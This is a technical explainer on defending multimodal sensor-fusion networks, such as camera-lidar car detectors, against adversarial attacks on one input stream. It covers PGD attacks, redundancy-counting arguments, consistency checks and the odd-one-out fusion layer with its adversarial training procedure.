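# Odd-one-out and consistency-based feature aggregation in multimodal networks

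## Background: fusion networks and attacks on one input stream

A multimodal network is a neural network that combines several kinds of input, such as camera images, sound and text, to produce one output. Each kind of input is called a modality, or stream. Driving systems use such networks to detect other vehicles from both camera images and laser scans. Other multimodal networks recognise an action in a video from the picture and soundtrack, or estimate a speaker's mood from words, voice and face.

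Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, give two reasons for combining streams. First, some information is complementary, meaning that only one stream carries it, as only a camera carries colour. Provably, all the streams together hold at least as much information about the answer as any one of them. Second, some information is redundant, meaning that several streams carry it, so if one sensor fails, the others should make up for it. No theorem guarantees that they will, and an attacker who controls a single stream can often decide the output of an ordinary network.

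### Encoders, embeddings and the fusion layer

A car detector built by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, will serve as the example. It works on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving on public roads, and reads three streams: a colour camera frame, a depth map from lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and a second depth map that a separate network estimates from a pair of cameras. Each stream has its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a list of numbers called an embedding, or feature vector. A fusion layer then combines the three embeddings, and a final layer draws boxes around the cars. With $k$ streams $x_1, \dots, x_k$, encoders $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and $h$ for the fusion layer and everything after it, the whole network is

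$$f(x) = h\big(g_1(x_1),\, g_2(x_2),\, \dots,\, g_k(x_k)\big).$$

The stereo depth map also comes from cameras, so a sticker on a real car might disturb both the depth map and the colour image. Yang and colleagues avoid this by altering the three inputs digitally, one at a time.

Fusion networks differ in where they join the input streams. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. Early fusion concatenates raw inputs or low-level features and processes them jointly. Mid-level fusion processes each stream separately before merging the features. Late fusion keeps the streams separate until near the output, then combines predictions or high-level features. Usage varies, and some papers count any merging of features as early fusion. A method that compares streams needs them to be processed separately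 first, so the methods covered here use mid-level or late fusion.

Two types of fusion layer are considered standard. Concatenation fusion joins the embeddings end to end into one long vector and passes it to further layers. Mean fusion trains one network per stream and averages their outputs, as in soft voting.

### The single-source attack

Neural networks have a well-known weakness: a change to the input too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong output, if someone chooses the change for that purpose. A single-source attack makes such a change to one stream and leaves all the others clean. Yang and colleagues define the attack on stream $i$ as

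$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $x_{-i}$ is all the streams except $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while keeping the size of $\delta$ within a limit $\epsilon$. In the KITTI experiments, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single input value, and $\epsilon$ is 16/256, so no pixel value can change by more than a sixteenth of its range.

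A practical argument for the restriction to one stream is that sensors that are not physically coupled seldom fail together. The restriction also matches most known attacks. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles and found that the great majority target a single sensor.

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked stream, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker then moves all the pixels a small step $\alpha$ in those directions, cuts back any change that has outgrown the budget (the projection), and repeats:

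$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta,\,x_{-i}),\,y\big)\Big).$$

Yang and colleagues use ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which here increases the loss despite its name. Because PGD is a local search, it can miss the worst change, so it can show that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust.

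The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In an adaptive white-box attack, the attacker knows every weight of the network, including those of any defence, and computes the gradient through all of it. In a transfer attack, which is weaker, the attacker builds a separate model that reads only the target stream, attacks that model, and feeds the result to the real network. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that multiplies each stream's features by learned gates, on a network that names the verb for an action in a kitchen video. The defended network got 60.9% of verbs right on clean data, 56.9% under a transfer attack on the visual stream, and 26.0% under an adaptive attack on the same stream. Only an adaptive attack properly tests a defence that looks for disagreement between streams, because only an adaptive attacker can search for a change that makes the answer wrong without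 being detected.

### What happens to an ordinary network

When one of three streams is attacked, having two clean streams does not protect the detector. The table gives the car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there. The oracle is a comparison model that uses only the two clean streams.

| Fusion | No attack | Camera attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
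|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The oracle's row shows that any two of the streams contain nearly everything the detector needs. The ordinary networks also received the clean streams, so missing information cannot explain their collapse.

The same thing happened on EPIC-Kitchens, the collection of kitchen videos, where the streams are picture, motion and sound. With concatenation, accuracy on verbs fell from 59.0% to 0.1% when the picture was attacked, and to 0.2% or less when either of the other streams was. With mean fusion, it fell from 56.8% to between 0.3% and 0.4%. On CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative, replacing one word per sentence reduced the accuracy of concatenation from 79.8% to 39.5%, below the 50% expected from a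 coin toss.

These attacks don't require much knowledge of the network. The transfer attack uses neither the fusion layer nor the clean streams, yet under it the concatenation network classified only 0.5% to 1.5% of verbs correctly. Requiring a specific wrong answer weakens the attack more than limiting the attacker's knowledge does. When Yang and colleagues aimed the attack at the label of a randomly chosen clip, the concatenation network still classified 16% to 19% of verbs correctly.

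These attacks are digital, but research closer to real driving conditions has found similar results. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar detectors with printable patches that only the camera picks up. The camera is the weaker input in such detectors, since lidar-only detectors far outperform camera-only ones. A patch on the target object still cut the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

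A clean camera may add little protection when the lidar is attacked. In the *ATLAS* benchmark, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated a roadside laser that erases a car from the lidar data. LoGoNet, a detector with both camera and lidar, missed the erased car in 68% to 100% of attacks, depending on the width of the erased sector. CenterPoint, which has only lidar, missed it in 77% to 100%. When the laser instead added a car that did not exist, LoGoNet reported it in 11% to 37% of cases and CenterPoint in 10% to 32%. The comparison is rough because the two detectors differ in more than the camera, but it shows little sign that the camera protected LoGoNet. Zhang, Panse and colleagues note that LoGoNet uses the image to enrich the lidar features without explicitly checking that the two agree.

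There is one apparent exception. Zhou and colleagues found that corrupting the radar barely hurt camera-radar detectors, while blurring the camera image hurt them a good deal. Their explanation is that these detectors rest mainly on the camera and filter or down-weight the radar points before fusion. That is robustness to a stream the network hardly uses. (The radar corruptions were also generic ones, which nobody had optimised against the detectors.)

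### Why the clean streams do not help

A small linear example shows the mechanism. Suppose a network averages the scores from three streams, where a positive score means "car" and a negative score means "no car". On a clean scene, each stream's score is 1, so the mean is 1. If an attacker pushes the camera's score down to −8, the mean becomes (−8 + 1 + 1)/3 = −2, and the network no longer detects the car. With $k$ streams, the mean moves by $1/k$ of the change in any one score. Adding clean streams therefore dilutes the attack, but the attacker can compensate with a larger change, because an ordinary encoder doesn't limit its output to a fixed range.

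An attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 1/16$ can move a score that far because it moves every pixel in the harmful direction at once. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w$, the best attack shifts it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The camera frames in the KITTI detector have 1280 × 380 pixels in three colours, or about 1.46 million numbers. If each number has a weight of 0.0001, positive or negative, the attack shifts the score by about 9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.008. This is why a network can pass every test with noisy sensors and still fail under attack.

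Kim and Ghosh work out the case with redundant and complementary information. In their model the answer depends on three hidden components: $z_1$, which only the first source carries; $z_2$, which only the second carries; and $z_3$, which both carry. The true weights are $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$. A linear fusion model that makes no errors on clean data has the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (\beta_1^\top z_1 + g_1^\top z_3) + (\beta_2^\top z_2 + g_2^\top z_3), \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3.$$

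Clean data determine only the sum of $g_1$ and $g_2$, so the model can divide the shared component between the two sources in any way without changing its clean accuracy. This division does affect its robustness to attack. A bounded attack on source 1 lowers the model's margin (its distance from the wrong answer) by $\epsilon(\|\beta_1\|_1 + \|g_1\|_1)$, and an attack on source 2 lowers it by $\epsilon(\|\beta_2\|_1 + \|g_2\|_1)$. Neither reduction depends on the weights on the clean source.

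For example, suppose $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 10$. If training happens to settle on $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 9$, an attack on source 1 causes an error of $2\epsilon$ and an attack on source 2 an error of $10\epsilon$. Training against single-source attacks can reduce the worst-case error to $6\epsilon$ by moving the weights to $g_1 = g_2 = 5$. A linear model that keeps its clean accuracy cannot do better, because it can only move vulnerability from one source to the other.

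Deep networks behave roughly linearly for small changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* to estimate how vulnerable each stream is. To first order, the rise in loss from an attack on stream $m$ is proportional to $\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\| \cdot \|x_m\|$, the size of the gradient for that stream times the size of its features. The clean streams affect this estimate only through that gradient. Better encoders might shrink the gradient, but improving ordinary accuracy does not seem to be enough. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that recent lidar detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors.

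A deep fusion layer could in principle learn to discount a faulty input stream, but it will not learn this from clean data, where no stream contradicts the others the way an attacked one does.

A car twenty metres ahead should appear in the camera image, the lidar depth map and the stereo depth map. If two of the embeddings fit a car and the third fits an empty road, something is probably wrong with the third. Averaging hides this conflict. The scores −8, 1 and 1 have the same mean as −2, −2 and −2, although in the first case one stream conflicts with the other two and in the second all three indicate a clear road. A fusion layer can treat these cases differently if it compares the streams before combining them, either by a fixed rule such as the median or with a small network trained to pick the odd one out.

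## What disagreement reveals with two streams and with three

A fusion layer can compare its streams for detection (noticing that some stream is wrong), identification (finding which stream is wrong) or correction (giving the right answer anyway). Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, define the first two formally for self-driving software. They represent the possible faults as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each fault that is present. Detection means determining whether the list contains a 1, and identification means determining where the 1s are, so identifying a fault always includes detecting it.

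A network can correct for a faulty stream without identifying it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that many fusion methods successfully mask a degraded sensor but do not establish which sensor it was. Even when the faulty stream is identified, leaving it out may not restore accuracy. In the kitchen-video experiments of Yang and colleagues, the oracle is given the identity of the attacked stream, the picture, and leaves it out. It still gets only 31.4% of nouns right, compared with 42.1% for an ordinary network with three clean streams, because motion and sound do not carry everything that the picture does.

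### Counting streams that measure the same thing

In the simplest case, every stream measures the same quantity and would be enough on its own. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and report 20, 20 and 35 metres. If we ignore noise for now and assume that at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance must be 20 metres, because 35 would make two sensors wrong and any other value would make all three wrong. The comparison therefore detects the fault, identifies the third sensor as the faulty one and gives the correct distance.

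If we remove one of the sensors that reported 20, the remaining readings are 20 and 35. We can still tell that a sensor is faulty because the readings disagree. But we can't tell which one, because either reading could be the true distance, and exactly one sensor would be wrong in each case. Averaging the readings gives 27.5, which is wrong either way.

The same reasoning works for $N$ sensors of which up to $f$ are wrong. If two different distances could both explain the readings, there can be at most $2f$ readings, because each reading conflicts with at least one of the two distances and each distance may conflict with at most $f$ readings. So with $2f+1$ or more sensors, only one distance fits. With $2f$ or fewer, an attacker can create a tie by making half of the sensors report the same false distance. Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated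 Vehicles*, prove that the true distance is recoverable if and only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Detection needs only $f+1$ sensors, because one clean sensor is enough to contradict the others.

| Sensors | Most wrong sensors that agreement can always detect | Most wrong sensors that agreement can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
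| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Computer hardware has long used the same rule. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes processors that run in lockstep, where two units doing the same work can expose a fault and three can mask it by majority vote. Aircraft electronics often use the three-unit version.

The majority vote assumes that only one unit fails at a time. Readings of 20, 20 and 35 would also appear if the true distance were 35 and two sensors had failed in the same way. This can happen without an attacker, for example when two classifiers trained on similar data make the same mistake. Antonante and colleagues use this case to show how a consistency test can pass when everything it checks is wrong. An attacker can also cause matching failures deliberately, and Khan (2026) simulated this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* with false camera and lidar evidence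 that agreed.

### Keeping the most consistent subset

Real sensors are noisy, so even clean ones never agree exactly. Yang and Lv handle this with an algorithm for vehicles driving in a platoon, where each vehicle has $N$ sensors measuring the distance $d$ to the vehicle in front. The designer assumes that at most $q$ of them are under attack, with $q < N/2$. At every moment the algorithm does the following:

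1. It forms every subset $J$ of $N-q$ sensors.
2. It averages the readings $D_i$ in each subset to get $\hat d_J$.
3. It finds the largest deviation inside each subset, $\pi_J = \max_{i \in J} |\hat d_J - D_i|$.
4. It keeps the subset with the smallest $\pi_J$ and outputs that subset's average.

For readings of 20, 20 and 35 with $q=1$, there are three subsets of two sensors. The subset with both 20s has an average of 20 and a deviation of 0. The other two each contain 20 and 35, so their average is 27.5 and their deviation is 7.5. The algorithm outputs 20. With only two sensors, guarding against one attacked sensor would require subsets of a single sensor. Each of these has a deviation of 0, so they tie.

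The algorithm comes with a guarantee. If noise never moves a clean reading by more than $\nu$, the output is within $3\nu$ of the true distance, however large the attack. The proof takes three steps:

- At least one subset contains only clean sensors. Its average is within $\nu$ of the truth and so is each of its readings, so its largest deviation is at most $2\nu$. The subset that the algorithm keeps deviates no more than that.
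- The kept subset has $N-q$ members, of which at most $q$ are under attack. Since $N-2q \ge 1$, at least one member is clean.
- The output is within $2\nu$ of that clean reading, and the clean reading is within $\nu$ of the truth.

The algorithm does not require the value of $\nu$. It also works when the attacker switches sensors over time, as long as fewer than half are under attack at any moment.

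Yang and Lv prove only that the output's error is bounded, though they call the output attack-free. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the clean sensors report 19 and 21, and the attacked sensor reports 21.5. The most consistent pair is 21 and 21.5, so the algorithm keeps the attacked sensor and drops a clean one. The output, 21.25, is still close to the true distance, even though the algorithm misidentified the attacked sensor.

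Identification was also harder than detection in their simulation, which used a lidar, a radar and an ultrasonic sensor, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres to the ultrasonic readings. The detection step raises an alarm if any reading in a time window is too far from the average of all three. It succeeded every time. The identification step picks a random sensor from the kept subset and flags every sensor that differs from it by more than noise allows. It correctly named the ultrasonic sensor in 13 of 20 tests. Both steps, unlike the fusion, require knowing how noisy each sensor is. Because the errors were random, the simulation provides little evidence about an attacker who chooses them carefully.

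### Detectors with only two streams

Many multimodal systems have only two streams, such as picture and sound or camera and radar. By the counting rule, comparing the two can show that they conflict but not which one is wrong.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) describes a detector of this kind for a speech recogniser that uses sound and the speaker's lips. Each clip is run through SyncNet, a separate network that estimates whether picture and sound are in time. SyncNet measures the distance between the embedding of a five-frame video window and the embeddings of the sound at different offsets, up to a second either way. In a clean clip, one offset should fit much better than the rest. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest distance, and a low score signals an attack.

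The attacks changed picture and sound at once, using full knowledge of the recogniser. Some took a single gradient step and others repeated small steps, much as PGD does. The table gives results for the single-word recogniser at the largest and smallest limits on the size of the change. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clean clip scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

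| Attack | Words recognised | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | – |
| Single step, largest change | 10.4% | 0.99 |
| Single step, smallest change | 38.3% | 0.83 |
| Repeated steps, largest change | 0% | 0.90 |
| Repeated steps, smallest change | 0.07% | 0.77 |

For attacks on whole sentences, the average AUC was between 0.74 and 0.90. The detector does better than chance, but it is weakest against the attacks that do the most damage for the least change. The attacks also targeted only the recogniser and did not try to keep the synchronisation score high, so the detector would probably do worse against an attacker who adapted to it. Because the score describes the pair of streams, it cannot show whether the problem is in the picture or the sound.

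A 2025 survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, still lists this score among the defences. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) introduces an attack that makes picture and sound mismatch, and its defence is instead to train the model on attacked examples.

For camera and radar, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the two distance estimates $d^c$ and $d^r$ relative to their uncertainties $\sigma^c$ and $\sigma^r$:

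$$e = \frac{|d^c - d^r|}{\sigma^c + \sigma^r}.$$

If the camera measures 35 metres and the radar 20, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre, then $e = 7.5$, a strong conflict. But $e$ would be the same if the two readings were swapped. As Zhou and colleagues note, disagreement does not always reveal which sensor is responsible.

The existing models in the study mostly rely on the camera instead of working out which sensor is wrong, so they handle radar errors well but camera errors badly. For CRN, one of the two object detectors, no radar attack lowered average precision by more than 8%, while the strongest camera blurs lowered it by about a quarter. For one of the depth-estimation models, the worst radar attack raised the average error by 13%, while the worst camera attack multiplied it by five.

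### Breaking the tie with time

Zhou and colleagues propose consistency over time as an extra cue. A small model would predict the current scene from earlier fused data and the car's own motion, and the system would compare each sensor with that prediction. If the car ahead was 21 metres away a moment ago and the gap was closing slowly, a reading of 20 metres is plausible but 35 is not. They have not tested this design.

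Robotics has used a version of the idea for a long time. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state of the world and predicts each new measurement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a test for each sensor based on the difference $\tilde z$ between measurement and prediction, and on the expected covariance $S$ of that difference:

$$\text{NIS} = \tilde z^\top S^{-1} \tilde z.$$

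When everything works, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can set a limit that clean readings seldom exceed. If the filter predicts 20.4 metres with a variance of 1, a radar reading of 20 gives 0.16 and a camera reading of 35 gives about 213. The limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.84, so the radar passes and the camera fails. The textbook's example is a rainstorm in which camera measurements sometimes fail the test while the radar stays normal. The filter can then give the camera less weight until it recovers.

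The prediction acts as a third stream, but it isn't independent because it comes from earlier readings of the same sensors. An attacker who shifts a reading gradually might stay under the limit at every step and pull the prediction along. Large faults can also contaminate it. In *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021), faulty measurements briefly entered the vehicle's estimate before the detector caught them, and they sometimes shifted the estimate so far that the detector started to flag healthy sensors. When the experiment removed the redundant radar and lidar, true detections fell by only 4%, to 68%, but false alarms on healthy readings rose to 22%. Losing redundancy harmed identification more than detection, which is consistent with the counting argument.

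A vehicle can also act to find out which of two disagreeing sensors is faulty. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the sensors should report under each possible fault and chooses control inputs that make the faults easier to tell apart.

### Why learned streams do not follow the count

The $2f+1$ rule assumes that every stream carries the whole answer, but most streams in a multimodal network carry only part of it. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule to this case for noise-free linear systems. It defines a security index $\delta$ as the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between any two possible states of the system. Checking the sensors for agreement can always detect an attack on fewer than $\delta$ sensors and correct an attack on fewer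 than $\delta/2$. For $N$ interchangeable sensors, $\delta = N$, which gives the original rule. If seven sensors have an index of only 5, an attack on three of them can be impossible to correct, although three is less than half of seven.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives a similar example with five sensors, two of them under attack. The same readings fit one state if sensors 4 and 5 are under attack, and another state if sensors 2 and 3 are. Sensor 1 would give the same reading in both states, so its reading cannot distinguish between them.

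The extreme case is information that only one stream carries. Only the camera records whether a traffic light is red or green, so $\delta = 1$ for that question, and an attack that changes the colour contradicts nothing in the lidar or radar. Adding more streams that carry no colour information does not help. Nobody can calculate $\delta$ for a deep network in this way, but the same problem appears in practice. Yang and colleagues found the attacked stream harder to identify in kitchen videos than in driving scenes, which they attribute to the smaller overlap between picture, motion and sound.

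Clean streams also disagree. A camera can show a car where the lidar detects only the flat surface of a billboard, and a microphone can pick up someone outside the picture. Calibration faults, which Possenti and colleagues treat as a separate category, can shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. A detector therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can keep the disagreement they cause within that tolerance. A detector that tolerates too little rejects good data. Even the trained detector of Yang and colleagues flags some clean clips.

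A designer must also choose what to compare. The embeddings of a picture and a sound come from different encoders, so they cannot be meaningfully subtracted the way two distances in metres can. One solution is to have each stream make its own prediction and compare the predictions. Yang and colleagues tried this, but found that a network comparing the raw embeddings was generally better at spotting the attacked stream. They suggest that the embeddings contain useful context that the predictions lack.

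Another possible reason is that attacks leave traces. In the counting argument, a reading of 35 metres looks the same whether the sensor measured it or an attacker made it up. An embedding contains many more numbers, and an attack may push them into combinations that clean inputs rarely produce. A network trained on attacked examples could learn to recognise such combinations in a single stream and so identify the attacked stream even when there are only two.

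The results of Ma and colleagues hint at this effect. With the largest permitted change, the recogniser got 10.4% of words right after a single-step attack and none after a repeated-step attack, which distorted the picture only about half as much. The AUC for detecting the attack fell from 0.99 with a single step to 0.90 with repeated steps, so the synchronisation score probably responds in part to the noise itself. If it measured only how far the streams conflict over the spoken word, the more successful attack should have been at least as easy to detect.

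The traces an attack leaves can break a tie, but they offer no guarantee comparable to the $2f+1$ rule. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a change that leaves fewer traces, whereas an attacker limited to one stream cannot alter the clean streams' outputs.

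## How the odd-one-out fusion layer works

Yang and colleagues took the central idea of their fusion layer from a method for learning from unlabelled video. In *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning With Odd-One-Out Networks*, Fernando, Bilen and colleagues (2016) gave a network several clips from the same video, only one of which had its frames out of order, and the network had to pick out that clip. The data doesn't need to be labelled by hand because the correct answer is known when the frames are shuffled. The method was meant to learn features for recognising actions, not to defend against attacks.

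With $N$ ordered clips and one shuffled clip, the task is a choice among $N+1$ answers. The shuffled clip appears at a random position, since otherwise the network could give the same answer every time. Each clip passes through its own branch, all branches share the same weights, and a fusion layer then joins the resulting vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{N+1}$. Fernando and colleagues tried concatenating them and also tried summing their pairwise differences:

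$$d = \sum_{j>i} (v_j - v_i).$$

With three clips, this equals $2(v_3 - v_1)$, so the middle clip cancels out. If $d$ is close to zero, the first and third clips are alike and the middle one must be the odd one. Otherwise the odd clip is at one end, and the network has to tell which end from the direction of $d$.

A shuffled clip can be recognisable by itself, since an earlier method trained a network to judge whether a single sequence of frames was in order. Fernando and colleagues discuss that method, but their claim that no network could solve the odd-one-out task by looking at clips one at a time seems too strong. A network may likewise recognise an attacked stream by the traces of the attack, without comparing it with the others.

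### Earlier gates and ensembling layers

Fusion networks could already weight their streams differently for each input by using a gate, a small network that computes the weights. In *Choosing Smartly* (2017), each modality has its own classifier, and the gate combines the classifiers' outputs using weights that sum to one. The gate takes the classifiers' internal features as input and learns only from the error of the combined classification. If giving the depth sensor more weight in poor light reduces that error, the gate will learn to do so.

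Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, put a gate inside a camera-lidar detector. It concatenates the two feature maps $F_1$ and $F_2$ and applies one convolution and a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$w_1 = \sigma(C_1 * [F_1, F_2] + b_1), \qquad w_2 = \sigma(C_2 * [F_1, F_2] + b_2).$$

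The layer then multiplies each stream's features by that stream's weight map, location by location. The two weights don't have to sum to one, so the gate can raise or lower both at once. During training, Kim and colleagues blanked inputs at random, covered objects with black boxes, over-lit parts of the image or added noise. They trained the whole network on the detection loss, without labels for which stream they had damaged.

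A gate of this form cannot check whether two streams agree. A convolution is a weighted sum, and each encoder reads only its own stream, so the score inside the sigmoid always has the form $A(x_1) + B(x_2)$. Suppose the score should be high when both streams show a car or both show an empty road, and low when they conflict. Then $A(\text{car}) + B(\text{car})$ and $A(\text{empty}) + B(\text{empty})$ must both exceed some threshold, while $A(\text{car}) + B(\text{empty})$ and $A(\text{empty}) + B(\text{car})$ must both stay below it. This is impossible because the first two scores have the same total as the last two. The gate can respond to a blank or noisy image, but not to a conflict between two streams that each look normal. Kim and colleagues found that adding layers to the gate did not help, which is unsurprising because the faults they trained on are all visible within a single stream.

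Learning from the final loss alone causes another problem, which Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, call fusion weight inconsistency. The weights can be unstable and fail to track which streams matter, and a gated network sometimes does worse than one with no gate. Their remedy is to give each stream an auxiliary network that attempts the task using that stream only. The training loss becomes

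$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \alpha \sum_{k} w_k \mathcal{L}_k + \beta \sum_{k} (w_k - t_k)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss of stream $k$'s auxiliary network and $t_k$ is a target that falls as $\mathcal{L}_k$ rises. If the camera's auxiliary network does badly on an example, the last term pulls the camera's weight down. The middle term trains the auxiliary networks, and the factor $w_k$ keeps one broken sensor from dominating the total. In the simplest version $t_k$ is a fixed function of the loss. A later version learns the function, under the constraint that a stream's target never rises with its own loss. Shim and colleagues remove the auxiliary networks after training. Their gate therefore learns from a separate target for every stream, but the target measures how useful the stream is by itself and not whether it fits the others.

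The latent ensemble layer of Kim and Ghosh has no gate. Plain averaging combines the fifth channel of the camera features with the fifth channel of the lidar features, although the two may represent different things. The latent ensemble layer learns which channels to mix. If $[z]_k$ is the $k$-th channel of all the streams' features stacked together, output channel $j$ is

$$[\hat z]_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^{(j)}_k [z]_k\Big),$$

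where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and a penalty keeps most of the weights small. A channel that only the camera provides can survive the fusion unmixed. After training, however, the weights are the same for every input. A channel that takes 60% of its weight from the camera still does so when the camera is under attack, and the only adaptive element is the ReLU, which shuts a channel off when its sum turns negative.

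Kim and Ghosh trained the layer by alternating between clean and corrupted data. On a corrupted step, the algorithm corrupts one source at a time, computes the loss for each, and updates the network using only the largest loss. The corruption was random noise or missing scan lines, not worst-case attacks.

### From embeddings to a weighted sum of experts

Yang and colleagues start from an ordinary fusion network trained on clean data. They keep its encoders $g_1, \dots, g_k$ frozen and replace the fusion layer with an odd-one-out network and a set of experts.

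The odd-one-out network $o$ takes all the embeddings $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$, where $z_i = g_i(x_i)$, and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The $i$-th is the probability that stream $i$ is inconsistent with the others, and the last is the probability that every stream is clean. The streams keep fixed positions, unlike the clips in the video task, so output 1 of the car detector always refers to the camera.

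The network can be small. Two fully connected layers, for example, are enough to compare values from different streams, which the single-layer gate could not do. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the first layer can compute $a-b$ and $b-a$ and set whichever is negative to zero. The second layer can then add the results to get $|a-b|$. For embeddings from different encoders, training also has to find quantities worth comparing.

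The $k+1$ experts are shallow networks $e_1, \dots, e_{k+1}$. Expert $e_i$ reads every stream except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ reads them all:

$$e_i(z) = \mathrm{NN}_i(\oplus z_{-i}) \ \text{ for } i \le k, \qquad e_{k+1}(z) = \mathrm{NN}_{k+1}(\oplus z),$$

where $\oplus$ denotes concatenation. In the car detector there are four experts:

| Expert | Reads | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | lidar depth, stereo depth | probability that the camera is the odd one |
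| $e_2$ | camera, stereo depth | probability that the lidar depth is the odd one |
| $e_3$ | camera, lidar depth | probability that the stereo depth is the odd one |
| $e_4$ | all three | probability that none is |

The output of the fusion layer is the sum of the experts, weighted by these probabilities:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z).$$

The final layers then turn $z_{\text{output}}$ into boxes or class scores. A gate reduces the camera's influence by multiplying its features by a small number, whereas $e_1$ takes no input from the camera. An attack on the camera can therefore change the weight that $e_1$ receives, but not its output.

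The weighted sum comes from the mixture-of-experts layer that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used to build very large language models with less computation. In their layer, all experts receive the same input and each becomes a specialist during training. Yang and colleagues instead fix each expert's speciality in advance by choosing which streams it receives. Xue and Marculescu (2022), in *Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, also give experts different subsets of the streams, but they do so for efficiency, so that easy examples can skip the streams that need the most computation. Three streams allow up to seven such experts. The odd-one-out layer uses four, one for each pair of streams and one for the full set, so it can exclude only one stream at a time.

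### Training against its own attacks

The odd-one-out network learns from a cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving the correct answer a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{odd}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log o(z)_{k+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i\Big].$$

Here $z_i^*$ is the embedding of stream $i$ after an attack. The first term covers the clean example, and each of the others covers an attack on one stream. With three streams, a network that assigns every answer a probability of 0.25 has a loss of $4 \ln 4 \approx 5.5$. If it assigns each correct answer 0.85, the loss falls to about 0.65. As in the video task, the labels need no human annotation, because the training program chooses which stream to attack.

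A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, measures how well the whole network does its actual job on the same clean and attacked inputs. One training update goes as follows:

1. Set the running totals $\ell_{\text{odd}}$ and $\ell_{\text{task}}$ to zero.
2. Draw an example $x$ with its correct answer $y$, and compute the clean embeddings $z$.
3. Add $-\log o(z)_{k+1}$ to $\ell_{\text{odd}}$, which penalises suspicion of clean data.
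4. Run the experts and the final layers on $z$, and add the error of their output to $\ell_{\text{task}}$.
5. For stream $i$, compute the attack $\delta^{(i)}$ against the complete defended network in its current state.
6. Encode the attacked input to get $z_i^* = g_i(x_i + \delta^{(i)})$.
7. Add $-\log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i$ to $\ell_{\text{odd}}$, which penalises failure to name stream $i$.
8. Run the experts and the final layers on the attacked embeddings, and add the error to $\ell_{\text{task}}$.
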